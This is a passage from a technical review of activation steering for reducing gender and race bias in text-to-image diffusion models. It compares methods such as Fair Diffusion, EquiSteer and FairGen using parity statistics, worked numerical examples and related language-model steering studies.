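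Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating noise from rotation in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. They studied 20 concepts, such as "humorous" and "maritime", in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, giving 500 differences per layer. The models then wrote free-form answers, which another language model scored for coherence and for how strongly they expressed the concept.

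With this design, they could divide the variation in direction between its sources. On average, 42% came from the question, 16% from the wording of the instructions, and 42% from particular combinations of the two. The question is the closest counterpart to the scene in an image prompt. If the variation were pure noise, the question would still account for about 20% of it, because there were 100 questions and only five instruction pairs. The observed share is about twice that, so some of the rotation is probably real. The concepts with the largest question effects in one model also tended to have the largest in the others, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.87.

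Robertson and colleagues summarise the rotation in a ratio they call granularity:

granularity = average cosine between differences for the same question / average cosine between all differences

High granularity means that the five instruction pairs agree on a direction for each question, but that this direction rotates from one question to the next. Across the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score a single vector could reach. Its correlation with the number of attempts needed to get close to that score was 0.37 to 0.44, depending on the statistic. So rotation makes steering harder, but it explains only about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

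Robertson and colleagues conclude that a useful single direction often exists but takes many attempts to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. Many earlier studies used the same layer for every concept, which can make a good vector seem ineffective. When they limited the search to the 15 layers where the differences agreed most, the average number of attempts needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score hardly changed. However, high-granularity concepts still scored clearly below plain prompting, even after a long search.

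*HyperSteer* (2025) offers weaker evidence that the differences between prompts may be small. It trains a network to generate a new steering vector for each prompt, yet the vectors for the same concept were closely aligned. The test prompts were similar, so this result does not show how far the vectors would diverge on more varied prompts.

### Measurements in image models

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent measurement for a diffusion model, which would record the change for one attribute under many prompts and compare the directions. Applying the language-model findings to image models is therefore an inference. In most of the language-model experiments, researchers add a vector at one layer and look at a single answer. In a diffusion model, the vector usually affects many image positions over dozens of steps, and later steps can amplify or undo an error.

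Some earlier results suggest that the change required in diffusion models varies between prompts. Lee and Kim's text offsets generalised poorly when they came from a single prompt, and adding the word "successful" to prompts about carpenters greatly weakened the effect of one set of h-space vectors. Both results could be due to a change in the required strength as well as in the direction.

The closest direct measurement comes from Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They used FLUX.1 to generate images at five stages of an attribute, such as preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly for age. Only the words for the stage changed between prompts, and the starting noise stayed the same. For every concept they show, the activations for the three middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the extremes. As they increased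 the strength of a fixed steering vector, the image at first kept its original attribute, then jumped to the opposite extreme.

On a curved path, the right direction depends on the starting point. On a quarter circle, for example, the change that covers the first half is at a 45° angle to the one that covers the second. Butt and colleagues therefore fit a curve through all five stages, estimate where an activation lies on it, and add the change that leads to the desired point. In FLUX.1-schnell with one denoising step, this raised a score from 0.108 to 0.170 for how well the change in the image matches the change in the text. It also improved an image-quality measure from 47.9 to 28.6 (lower is better).

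A prompt that already implies an old person may therefore need a different change from one that implies a child. But each concept had only one template, so the experiment does not measure how much the direction varies between scenes. The lesson may also matter less for gender, which most debiasing tests treat as having only two values.

Other evidence suggests that fixed vectors can work across varied scenes. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for eight concepts, including age, emotion, object size and colour, using 100 pairs of edited images for each. They tested each vector on 20 descriptions of scenes with one subject, such as a wooden chair in a large empty room. Another model then compared each steered image with the unsteered one, with neither image labelled as steered or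 unsteered.

At the middle layers of the UniAR model, the judge detected the intended shift in 83% of cases, averaged over all strengths, including weak ones. In two other models the figures were only 43% and 44%, with ties counted as failures. Vectors built from text worked better than image vectors in these two models, so weak image vectors probably contributed to the low figures. All three models generate an image piece by piece, like words in a sentence, rather than by diffusion. The test is also less strict than one for gender parity, since a slightly happier face counts as a success.

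Left-or-right position was the only concept for which steering mostly failed. To move an object to the left, a model must add it at some image positions and remove it from others. Zeng and colleagues averaged the differences over all image positions and added the same vector everywhere, which would cancel these opposite changes.

Even clear disagreement between vectors would not show that different prompts need different directions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared its vectors for "smile" and "anime" with those of another effective method and found cosines close to zero. Two vectors at right angles can both work if they share a component that changes the attribute. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but they have the same effect if only the first number affects the smile.

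A researcher could test directly whether scenes rotate the direction by using Kolli and colleagues' matched prompts, which keep the occupation the same and change the scene. For each prompt, the researcher would generate images with and without the word "female" from the same starting noise and record the difference in activations. Repeating this with other starting noises would show how much the difference varies with the noise alone. The results would be evidence of rotation only if the differences varied more between scenes than between starting noises.

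### Which kinds of complexity should matter

A prompt's length alone gives little reason to expect a different direction. For example, mentioning the printing paper does not change what makes a nurse look male or female. Length can matter for methods that tie each vector to a position in the prompt, such as *SHIFT*, because extra words before "nurse" change which vector acts on that word.

The vector a prompt needs could depend on the scene. In a portrait, the face and hair show a person's gender, but in a picture of someone seen from behind repairing a car, clothing and build may matter more, so the required change could differ in direction. It could also differ in size when a method averages activations over the whole image. If the person fills 60% of a portrait but 15% of a scene, the same change to the person produces an average difference only a quarter as large in the scene. A vector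 added at every position also acts on more of the background in the scene, where it serves no purpose.

Words in a prompt that correlate with the attribute change the starting point for steering. A text encoder can associate "pink" with women, so a prompt for an assistant in pink may need a smaller change towards "female", and a larger one towards "male", than the same prompt without "pink". If the path between "female" and "male" is curved, the direction needed will also differ.

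When a picture contains several people, a single prompt can require conflicting changes. If the user wants the doctor to be a woman and the nurse to be a man, the image positions showing the doctor need the opposite change from those showing the nurse. If the two people take up equal space, these changes average to zero, so more training pairs or a better estimate of the mean would not help. The method would have to treat the two people separately, as Lee and Kim do.

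A prompt that already states the gender needs no change, so adding even a perfectly estimated direction would do harm.

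## Deciding whether to intervene and how strongly

Steering can fail even if one direction suits every prompt, because a prompt for a nurse and a prompt for a pilot may need very different steering strengths.

### The same push from different starting points

A simple model shows how much the starting point matters. Let p be the share of the less common gender without steering, and convert it to log-odds:

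b = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split has log-odds of 0. Suppose that steering towards a gender adds a fixed amount a to its log-odds, and that steering away subtracts the same amount. With a fair coin, the share after steering is

½ · σ(b + a) + ½ · σ(b − a)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts log-odds back into a share. The table uses a = 4. Its last column gives the push that would bring the share to 46%, the edge of Fair Diffusion's fair band.

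| Unsteered share | Log-odds b | Share when steered towards | Share when steered away | Share with a fair coin | Push needed for 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | −4.95 | 28% | 0.01% | 14% | 7.4 |
| 3% | −3.48 | 63% | 0.06% | 31% | 5.9 |
| 15% | −1.73 | 91% | 0.3% | 45% | 4.1 |

The direction works in all three cases, yet the same push almost balances one occupation and leaves another at 14%.

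This curve is an assumption for image generators, but it has some support in language models. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength grows. Experiments on real language models mostly showed the same shape. In the paper's theory, the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the context, so the paper suggests adapting the strength to the prompt.

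Fair Diffusion's measured shares only partly fit the example. *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Gaintseva and colleagues later used the same figures in their comparison. Men made up 16% of the steered nurses, close to the 14% in the example. Women made up 45% of the chief executives, which would take a push of about 5.7 instead of 4. But women also made up 74% of the pilots, which no value of a can produce. If the two pushes are equal, the push towards the common gender always succeeds more often than the push towards the rare one, so the rare gender cannot pass 50%.

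The two edits must therefore be unequal, but even unequal pushes would not explain the results if each were constant. Among nurses, nearly all the men must have come from the half of the images steered towards "male person", so that edit raised the share of men from 0.7% to about 32%. Among pilots, as the earlier calculation showed, the same edit lowered the share from 85% to at most 52%. This may be because the edit sometimes blurs gender instead of determining it, which would move the share of men towards the middle in both jobs. Kim and colleagues did find people with both breasts and moustaches in Fair Diffusion's images.

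The right strength also depends on the image model. The supplement to the published version, *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), reports results for Stable Diffusion 2 with the same settings, including an edit scale of 3. Women made up only 18% of the chief executives, compared with 45% with version 1.5. Men made up 49% of the teachers, compared with 21% with version 1.5.

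On average, Fair Diffusion cut the gender gap in Stable Diffusion 2 by 61%, from 0.444 to 0.175. Kang and colleagues had measured a cut of only 3% with the same model on HBE, so the model alone cannot explain their weak result. The prompts, settings or implementation must have contributed.

Small changes in wording seem to matter little. Kim and colleagues also tested 35 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five other templates, such as "a carpenter laughing" and "a carpenter in the workplace". Fair Diffusion cut the average distance from an even split by 59%, from 0.323 to 0.133, the same percentage as on the standard template. However, the prompts were all short, and the averages combine the five templates for each occupation, so opposite skews may partly cancel.

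### When the prompt already states the gender

Steering strong enough to balance the genders in images of "a doctor" may also change the gender in images of "a male doctor". Kim and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated the gender, generating 300 images for each of eight occupations. The table gives averages for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Parity gap, gender not stated | Women shown when requested | Men shown when requested |
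|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.403 | 100% | 99% |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.167 | 91% | 47% |
| Constant h-space vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues | 0.244 | 100% | 65% |
| Weak guidance, Kim and colleagues' own method | 0.167 | 99% | 97% |

Fair Diffusion chooses the steering direction with a fair coin, so if every edit overrode the prompt, the requested gender would appear in half the images. Its 47% for men is therefore close to a complete override. For "a photo of a male pilot", only 29% of the images showed men. Since half the images were steered towards "male person", men appeared in at most 58% of those, although the prompt also asked for a man and the unsteered model produced one 99% of the time.

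In Stable Diffusion 2 with Fair Diffusion, 73% of images followed the prompt when it asked for women and 77% when it asked for men. The strong tilt towards women thus seems specific to version 1.5, but Fair Diffusion seems to override prompts in both versions. The h-space results show that constant vectors also override prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the extreme case in language models, where the next word no longer depends on the prompt at very large steering strengths.

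Steering can also damage images that have nothing to do with gender. Kim and colleagues ran Fair Diffusion on captions of everyday photographs and got a cat with a partly human face and a giraffe with human features. Fair Diffusion's original lookup table would have skipped such captions, so they evidently didn't use it.

To avoid overriding the prompt, weak guidance limits where it changes the prompt's encoding. The text encoder always returns the same number of positions, so a short prompt is followed by an end marker and padding. Kim and colleagues subtract the encoding of an empty prompt from the encoding of "female", then add the difference to the prompt's encoding only from the end marker onwards. The sampler uses only the altered encoding at first, then alternates it with the original. When they added the difference at every position, the model generated mostly women even if the prompt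 said "male".

The method is based on the idea that a small push may be enough. In one experiment, adding noise to images of female chief executives and then denoising them with a prompt that didn't specify gender produced women more often than usual. This suggests that starting noises that lead to women lie close together, although traces of the original images in the noise could also explain the result.

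In practice, weak guidance was often not strong enough. On the standard template, it cut the average gap as much as Fair Diffusion did, but men's share of the nurses rose only from 0.7% to 3.9%. On the 35 occupations with other templates, it barely reduced the average distance from an even split, from 0.323 to 0.317.

### How EquiSteer sets the strength

*EquiSteer* separates the decision to steer from the choice of strength. It uses the *CASteer* method to compute a constant vector for each of the two genders from 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach".

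Generation starts with the gate. At one chosen layer in the first denoising step, the method takes the dot product of the activation h at each image position with the vector s for a gender, and keeps the largest:

g = max over positions of ⟨h, s⟩

A high value of g suggests that the prompt states this gender. The method uses the maximum because the evidence may appear in only part of the image. The threshold is halfway between the average g for prompts that state the gender and the average for prompts that don't. Gaintseva and colleagues calibrated it on cleaners and counsellors, two occupations not included in the test. If g exceeds the threshold for either gender, the model generates the image without steering.

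Otherwise, the method picks the target gender at random, with equal probability. At every layer and step, it then removes the part of the activation that lies along the gender vectors and adds the target vector at a stored strength α. This strength is the largest dot product at that layer and step, averaged over prompts that state the target gender.

If s has length 1 and the "male" vector is the exact opposite of the "female" one, both operations together amount to

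new h = h + (α − ⟨h, s⟩) · s

Take the vector s = (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example, steer towards "female" and suppose that α is 3.

| Activation | Component along s before | Size of the net push | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.0) | 2.20 | 0.80 | (2.64, 1.48) |
| (0.4, 1.6) | 1.28 | 1.72 | (1.78, 2.63) |
| (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.50 | 3.50 | (1.80, 2.60) |

All three activations end with a component of exactly 3 along s. Plain addition would have left their differences intact. An activation that already leans towards "female" gets a small push here, and one that leans towards "male" gets a large one. The direction and the stored strength are constant, but the net shift depends on the prompt and on the image position. (An optional last step rescales each activation to its original length, which changes the component again.)

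In terms of log-odds, the method replaces b with a fixed value instead of adding to it. If this component alone determined gender, and the values for the two genders were equally strong, choosing between them with a fair coin would produce each gender 50% of the time for every occupation. In real models, other parts of the activations also carry information about gender, so some skew can remain. The method also sets the component to the same value in the background as on the person, because it treats every image position alike.

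### What each part contributes

EquiSteer reduced the average gap over the eight occupations from 0.403 to 0.051 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Men made up 43% of the nurses. The average gap fell from 0.381 to 0.075 on SDXL and from 0.473 to 0.097 on SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention layers.

Gaintseva and colleagues also tested the method with parts of it switched off. They report how far each share is from 50%, so the percentages below assume that the requested gender stayed in the majority for every occupation.

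| Version, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Parity gap, gender not stated | Women shown when requested | Men shown when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection only | 0.165 | 98.1% | 87.9% |
| Injection and removal | 0.095 | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| Injection, removal and gate | 0.051 | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Injection alone is an ordinary fixed steering vector, and it balanced gender about as well as Fair Diffusion on the same template. Also removing the existing component helped most for nurses, cutting the gap from 0.39 to 0.15. The nurse result fits the log-odds example, in which the most skewed jobs need the largest push. But the gap for technicians, who were just as skewed, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the gap for teachers grew slightly.

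Removal also made the method override stated genders more often, because it erased the signal that the word "male" had produced. The gate fixed this almost completely.

The gate also reduced the gap for prompts that leave gender open, which is odd because it can only turn steering off for them. Sample size may partly explain this. The per-occupation gaps without the gate are all multiples of 0.01, which suggests 100 images per occupation, while the full method had 1,000. Chance would therefore inflate the gaps more in the first two rows.

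The size of the overall improvement is also uncertain. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering removed 87% of the gap in one experiment, leaving 0.051, but only 41% in another with the same settings, leaving 0.253. On SDXL, the gap after steering was 0.075 in the main result, but 0.098, 0.120 and 0.239 in other experiments with the same short prompt. These additional experiments used fewer images, but chance alone can't explain the largest differences, and Gaintseva and colleagues don't account for them.

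Labelling errors don't explain the weaker results. The automatic classifier's gender labels matched those of GPT-4o, a model that can label images, in at least 98% of cases, and GPT-4o's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human raters. The raters also found a skew in a sample of 50 SANA images spread over the eight occupations, where they counted 36% women without steering and 24% with EquiSteer. If every occupation were close to parity, the pooled share would be too, so a figure as low as 24% would be very unlikely.

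The method also worked on other attributes. In SDXL, the human raters labelled 68% of the people white without steering and 16% with it, against a target of 20%. Body type was harder to change. The classifier labelled all of SDXL's technicians "average build" without steering and 97% with it.

### Longer prompts and the gate

Gaintseva and colleagues then changed the prompts but kept the same vectors, gate layers and thresholds. The long prompts added a setting, lighting or an activity, such as working late at night or giving a presentation in a conference room. Another group of prompts described two people with different occupations. The table gives the gender gap without steering and with EquiSteer.

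| Prompts | SDXL | Reduction | SANA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 0.381 → 0.075 | 80% | 0.473 → 0.097 | 79% |
| Reworded short prompts | 0.376 → 0.100 | 73% | 0.457 → 0.100 | 78% |
| Long prompts with a scene | 0.333 → 0.120 | 64% | 0.444 → 0.049 | 89% |
| Two people | 0.262 → 0.045 | 83% | 0.295 → 0.155 | 48% |

So directions computed from simple prompts still worked for whole scenes. The long prompts resemble those in HBE but keep the occupations the same, so differences between roles cannot explain the results.

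Here too, a second run gave weaker results. With the same four long templates and the default threshold, the gap was 0.160 in SDXL and 0.156 in SANA, still 52% and 65% below the unsteered gaps in the table.

The gate accounts for much of the remaining gap. According to Gaintseva and colleagues, longer prompts produce larger dot products with the gender vectors even when they don't specify a gender. More of these prompts cross the fixed threshold, so the method treats them as if they specified a gender and doesn't steer them. If steering always worked when applied, a gap of 0.160 in SDXL would mean the gate had skipped about 48% of the images.

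To test this explanation, they multiplied the thresholds by a constant and left the vectors unchanged:

| Threshold multiplier | SDXL gap, short prompts | SDXL gap, long prompts | SDXL requested men / women shown | SANA gap, short prompts | SANA gap, long prompts | SANA requested men / women shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.256 | 99% / 100% | 0.463 | 0.380 | 100% / 100% |
| 1 (default) | 0.120 | 0.160 | 99% / 100% | 0.153 | 0.156 | 100% / 100% |
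| 1.5 | 0.105 | 0.137 | 99% / 100% | 0.070 | 0.074 | 100% / 90% |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.078 | 98% / 100% | 0.065 | 0.070 | 56% / 59% |

Raising the threshold halved the gap on long prompts in both models. This is strong evidence that the decision to intervene, not the steering direction, caused much of the gap, although a researcher who saw only the final images could easily have blamed the direction.

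The best multiplier differs between the models. Doubling the threshold hardly affected genders stated in the prompt in SDXL, but in SANA it caused the method to override them in over 40% of images. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore recommend about 2 for SDXL and 1.5 for SANA when prompts are long. But they checked stated genders only on short prompts, so a long prompt about "a male doctor" in a busy office could behave differently.

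The gate's score can separate short prompts perfectly and still need a different threshold for a paragraph. Gaintseva and colleagues measured the gate's accuracy as the probability that a prompt that states the attribute scores higher than one that doesn't. This was between 0.90 and 1.00 for gender, depending on the model and direction, and 1.00 for religion, disability and wealth. But the comparisons used pairs such as "a man" and "a muslim man", which are almost equally long, so they provide little evidence about whether the same threshold works for longer prompts. Most also used only 20 images of each kind.

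### Gates in language models

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a similar gate to make language models refuse harmful requests. A constant vector for refusal makes a model turn down harmless requests as well. They therefore added a second vector c, the condition vector, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model changes its activations only if the condition is met:

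new h = h + f · αv

Here v is the refusal vector, and f is 1 or 0. To set f, the method projects h onto c, computes the cosine similarity between h and this projection, and compares it with a threshold. An automatic search over the training prompts chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must lie above or below the threshold.

A constant direction can be selective if a separate test controls when it is applied. In the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 Chat, this approach raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, but for harmless ones only from 0% to 2.2%. In Hermes 2 Pro, the rates rose from 19.3% to 83.3% and from 1.0% to 2.4%. The selectivity depends on how accurately the test identifies the right prompts. When Lee and colleagues limited a model to one subject, the restriction worked better for subjects that differed clearly from the others,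 such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

Their gate uses cosine similarity because it depends on an activation's direction and not its size. EquiSteer's gate uses the dot product, which depends on both. A cosine gate might therefore be less sensitive to prompt length, but Gaintseva and colleagues did not test one.

*Where to Steer* (2026) describes conditional steering as turning steering on or off depending on the input, and proposes choosing the layer separately for each input as well.

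### Prompts with several people

EquiSteer makes one decision for the whole image. If a prompt describes a male doctor and a nurse of unspecified gender, the word "male" can stop the method from steering either of them. If it does steer, it pushes both people towards the same gender.

The low gap of 0.045 for two people in SDXL does not show that the method avoids this problem. The classifier gave each image a single gender label, though the prompt described two people. A model that drew two women in half of the images and two men in the other half could score perfectly without drawing a woman and a man together. The gap without steering was also smaller for two people than for one, partly because some prompts paired occupations with opposite stereotypes, such as a chief executive and a nurse.

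Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that the gate sometimes steers when it shouldn't and sometimes fails to steer when it should. They also acknowledge that each attribute needs its own calibration, and that more complex prompts will probably need different thresholds and strengths. When a prompt describes several people, they suggest using cross-attention to find each person's region of the image, then running a separate gate for each region. The same stored vectors could then be used to change the nurse without changing the male doctor.

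## Computing the direction from the prompt

EquiSteer reuses stored directions and adapts only whether to steer and how strongly. FairGen, which Kang and colleagues tested against Fair Diffusion, computes a new direction for each prompt by comparing two rewritten versions of it.

### Two versions of one prompt

For "A computer programmer works hard in office", a language model writes "A female computer programmer works hard in office" and "A male computer programmer works hard in office". At each steered step, the image model makes a noise prediction for both texts, and FairGen takes the difference:

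d = ε(z, k_f) − ε(z, k_m)

Here k_f and k_m encode the female and the male version. (The formula in the paper repeats the same text in both terms, which would always give zero, but the explanation around it describes this difference.)

The programmer and the office appear in both texts, so their effects should mostly cancel and leave the effect of gender. This works only if the texts match in everything else. If only the male version mentioned a laptop, d would also include the laptop's effect. The language model therefore writes both versions together.

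FairGen then mixes d with the ordinary prediction:

ε_new = w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · I · d

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and I is +1 to steer towards "female" and −1 to steer towards "male". Suppose a noise prediction had only three entries and w were 0.8:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prediction with the female version | 0.42 | −0.22 | 0.30 |
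| Prediction with the male version | 0.41 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Difference d | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Result for "female" (I = +1) | 0.322 | −0.162 | 0.160 |
| Result for "male" (I = −1) | 0.318 | −0.158 | 0.000 |

The sign matters for entry 3, where the two versions give different results, but entries 1 and 2 shrink by about a fifth with either sign. The weights add up to 1, but d is a difference between two predictions, so it contains almost none of the noise the sampler has to remove. As written, the formula therefore removes too little noise in the steered steps, which is a reason to keep w close to 1.

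FairGen and Fair Diffusion compute their directions in similar ways, despite the labels "adaptive" and "static". When Fair Diffusion steers towards "female person" and away from "male person", the two predictions without text cancel, leaving ε(z, "female person") − ε(z, "male person") before SEGA sets the small entries to zero. This difference has the same form as d, and both methods recompute their difference at every steered step from the image in progress. The main change in FairGen is that its texts also mention the programmer and the office.

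FairGen steers only in the middle quarter of the steps, for example steps 16 to 25 of 40. Kang and colleagues chose this period as a compromise between gender balance and faithfulness to the prompt, as the full scores from their timing test on HBE show:

| Steered steps | Gender bias score | Match between image and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.276 |
| First quarter | 0.496 | 0.283 |
| Middle quarter | 0.231 | 0.270 |
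| Last quarter | 0.276 | 0.257 |

### Training the rewriter

The language model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Kang and colleagues fine-tuned in two stages. They first trained it on example sentences paired with correct rewrites, which taught it to add the gender and change nothing else. In the second stage, the model wrote candidate pairs for other HBE prompts, and Stable Diffusion 2 generated images with them. They gave each pair a score that combined gender balance with how well the images matched the prompt. They then used the better half as good examples and the worse half as bad ones in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a language model more likely to produce preferred outputs.

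This training made little difference in the only test of it, which used the short prompts of Stable Bias. Asking the untrained language model for the two versions reduced the bias score from 0.798 to 0.203, which is 93% of the reduction achieved with full training. The score fell to 0.168 with the first training stage and to 0.160 with both. Training may matter more on scenario prompts, where the right place for the new word is harder to find.

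Kang and colleagues call FairGen training-free and list zero hours of training for it, compared with 43.5 hours for the fine-tuning method. The image model needs no training, but the zero excludes both stages of the rewriter's training, the second of which also requires generating and scoring images. Generating images with FairGen takes only about a fifth longer than generating them without steering.

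### What the memory contributes

FairGen also replaces Fair Diffusion's coin flip. It converts each prompt into a vector and looks for a stored cluster of similar prompts. If one is close enough, FairGen checks which gender has been too rare in that cluster's earlier images and sets I accordingly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. If earlier prompts about programmers produced mostly men, the next image of a programmer is likely to show a woman.

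This gives FairGen an advantage that has nothing to do with its direction, because coin flips leave a gap even if every edit succeeds. Over ten images, a fair coin produces exactly five women only 24.6% of the time. It misses by one image 41.0% of the time, by two 23.4%, by three 8.8%, by four 2.0% and by five 0.2%. The average deviation of the share from one half is

0.1 × 0.410 + 0.2 × 0.234 + 0.3 × 0.088 + 0.4 × 0.020 + 0.5 × 0.002 ≈ 0.123

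A memory can remove this deviation entirely by alternating between the genders.

How much this explains depends on the scale of the published scores, which are too high to be parity gaps. If they are differences between the share of men and the share of women, they are twice the parity gap. The lowest average score that a coin-flipping method can get is then 0.246. FairGen's 0.160 on Stable Bias and 0.231 on HBE with Stable Diffusion 2 are both lower, so no coin-flipping method could have matched them, however good its direction. On the scale that the paper defines, the limit would be 0.123, and both FairGen scores are above that.

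The memory can also make up for a weak edit. Suppose the unsteered model draws women in 3% of images, and the edit determines the gender in only half of the images it is applied to. If a fair coin decides whether to steer each image towards "female" or "male", 26.5% of the images will show women. If every image is steered towards "female", 51.5% will. With a memory that counts the women in the finished images, almost every image would be steered towards "female", and the result would be close to parity despite the weak edit. A low bias score therefore doesn't prove that FairGen's direction works better than a fixed one.

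None of the published ablations switches the memory off or combines it with fixed edit texts.

The memory also has drawbacks. If it places doctors and nurses in one cluster, it could balance the cluster by generating male doctors and female nurses. It also stores representations of users' prompts, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy problem. And because I is always +1 or −1, FairGen steers every prompt, even one for "a male doctor".

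### A learned transformation that is really a constant

Researchers can train a small module to produce the shift instead of rewriting each prompt. Such a module could produce a different shift for each prompt, but some modules in use vary the shift much less than their descriptions suggest.

Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, describe a learned "transformation" of the bottleneck activations. In their main experiments, this transformation simply adds a constant. It has two parts, v₁ and v₂, which they train with two losses:

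L₁ = ‖ε(z, "a person"; h + v₁) − ε(z, "a woman")‖²

L₂ = ‖ε(z, "a person"; h + v₁ + v₂) − ε(z, "a person")‖²

The first loss makes the prediction for "a person" resemble the one for "a woman". The second keeps it close to the original prediction to protect the rest of the picture. Training alternates between the two for 5,000 rounds, using partly denoised images that the model generates itself. Afterwards, the sampler adds the same fitted vector, v₁ + v₂, for every prompt.

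The second loss is lowest when v₂ completely cancels v₁, so the result depends on how much weight that loss gets and how long training with it lasts. The gender deviation ratio was 0.12 without v₂, 0.14 at the chosen setting, and 0.29 when Sreelatha and colleagues gave the second loss eight times as much weight.

On the WinoBias occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced the deviation from 0.68 to 0.14 for gender and from 0.56 to 0.16 for race. With "successful" added to the prompts, the deviations were nearly the same, at 0.15 for gender and 0.16 for race. For nurses, the earlier h-space vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues had left the deviation at 0.62, and RespoDiff reduced it to 0.09. A better constant in the same layer was therefore enough for nurses, without a direction specific to them. For construction workers, however, the deviation stayed at 0.81. For carpenters, it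 was 0.11 on the plain prompts but 0.59 with "successful", close to the 0.66 of the earlier vectors.

Sreelatha and colleagues also tried modules whose output depends on the activations. A small neural network left a gender deviation of 0.17 and a convolutional one left 0.16, so neither beat the constant shift, which left 0.14. This is one of the few direct comparisons between constant and input-adaptive steering in an image model, but the adaptive modules had little chance to do better. They were trained only on the neutral prompt "a person", which offered few examples of how the shift should differ between scenes, and the test prompts were short.

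The user's prompt affects the choice of vectors only in a proposed extension. Sreelatha and colleagues trained a second set of vectors with "a group of people" as the neutral prompt. A program could then choose the set whose neutral prompt is most similar to the user's. For "a group of friends on a picnic", the similarity was 0.87 to "a group of people" and 0.77 to "a person". The second set produced almost equal numbers of images labelled male and female for that prompt, with a deviation of 0.026 over 200 images. But each image received one label for the whole group, so the test doesn't show whether men and women appeared in the same image.

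Training for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fits on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and the added step has almost no overhead during generation. The method worked less well in SDXL, where it reduced the gender deviation from 0.72 to 0.26. In a small version of FLUX, the researchers applied the modules to the text representation instead, which reduced the deviation from 0.71 to 0.27.

### One direction with a variable strength

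Jiang, Li and colleagues gave the name *FairGen* to a different method, which trains one small adapter for each value of an attribute. A cross-attention layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The adapter adds a second term:

y = Wx + α · (q · x) · p

Here p and q are learned vectors and α is a fixed coefficient. The added term always lies along p, so its direction is constant in each layer, but its strength varies with the input through q · x.

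If p = (0.8, 0.6), q = (1, −0.5) and α = 1, the input (2.0, 1.0) gives q · x = 1.5 and a shift of (1.2, 0.9). The input (0.4, 1.6) gives q · x = −0.4 and a shift of (−0.32, −0.24), in the opposite direction. The adapter can thus change the size and sign of the shift for each input, but the shift is always parallel to p.

Training takes 1,000 rounds and needs no images. The adapter learns to reproduce the noise prediction that guidance towards a text such as "female" would give, so p and q encode a fixed instruction. During generation, the method picks an adapter at random, regardless of the prompt.

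Jiang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 images for each of 100 occupations. Fairness Discrepancy fell from 0.424 to 0.003 for gender and from 0.384 to 0.095 for race. The score must pool the occupations, which lets opposite skews cancel, because 0.003 is too low to be an average over occupations. Even with perfect control, chance would leave a discrepancy of about 0.056 for a typical occupation with 100 images, but only about 0.006 for all 10,000 images together. The prompts were also short, all of the form "a photo of the face of a ..., a person".

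The adapters worked best in the cross-attention layers, unlike the constant vectors that Zaleska and colleagues tested. When gender and race were balanced together, adapters in those layers left a discrepancy of 0.047, compared with 0.158 for adapters in the other layers. This may be because the adapters learn to imitate the effect of a text, and text enters the network through cross-attention.

### Shifts that follow the prompt or the picture

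In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) let the direction itself depend on the prompt. They average the prompt's text embedding over all words, and a small network turns the average into a code u of 16 numbers. In each steered layer, the code determines a scaling a(u) and an offset b(u), and the method adds

s · f(t) · (a(u) ⊙ ĥ + b(u))

to the activations. Here ĥ is a normalised version of the activations, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, s is the steering strength, and f(t) is a fixed schedule that starts the steering late in denoising. Two prompts can therefore receive different offsets, and the scaling also makes the shift depend on the picture.

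The default module has 0.88 million parameters, about 0.1% of the U-Net's size, and trains in about 20 minutes on roughly 250 paintings in one style. In a timing test with a slightly larger module, steering added about 3 milliseconds to a baseline of 45 milliseconds.

Wu and Summa tested it only on artistic styles, such as Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e. In all four styles, raising s steadily strengthened the style and preserved less of the original picture. They also extracted a single fixed direction from the trained module's shifts. At the same level of preservation, it achieved about 69% of the module's change in style. This suggests that adapting to the prompt helps, but the fixed direction also lost the scaling of the activations. A fairer baseline would keep both the scaling and the offset, and train them with one code for all prompts. Style is also a fairly easy target, because a change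 anywhere in the picture can contribute to it. Wu and Summa explicitly don't claim that their results extend to other attributes.

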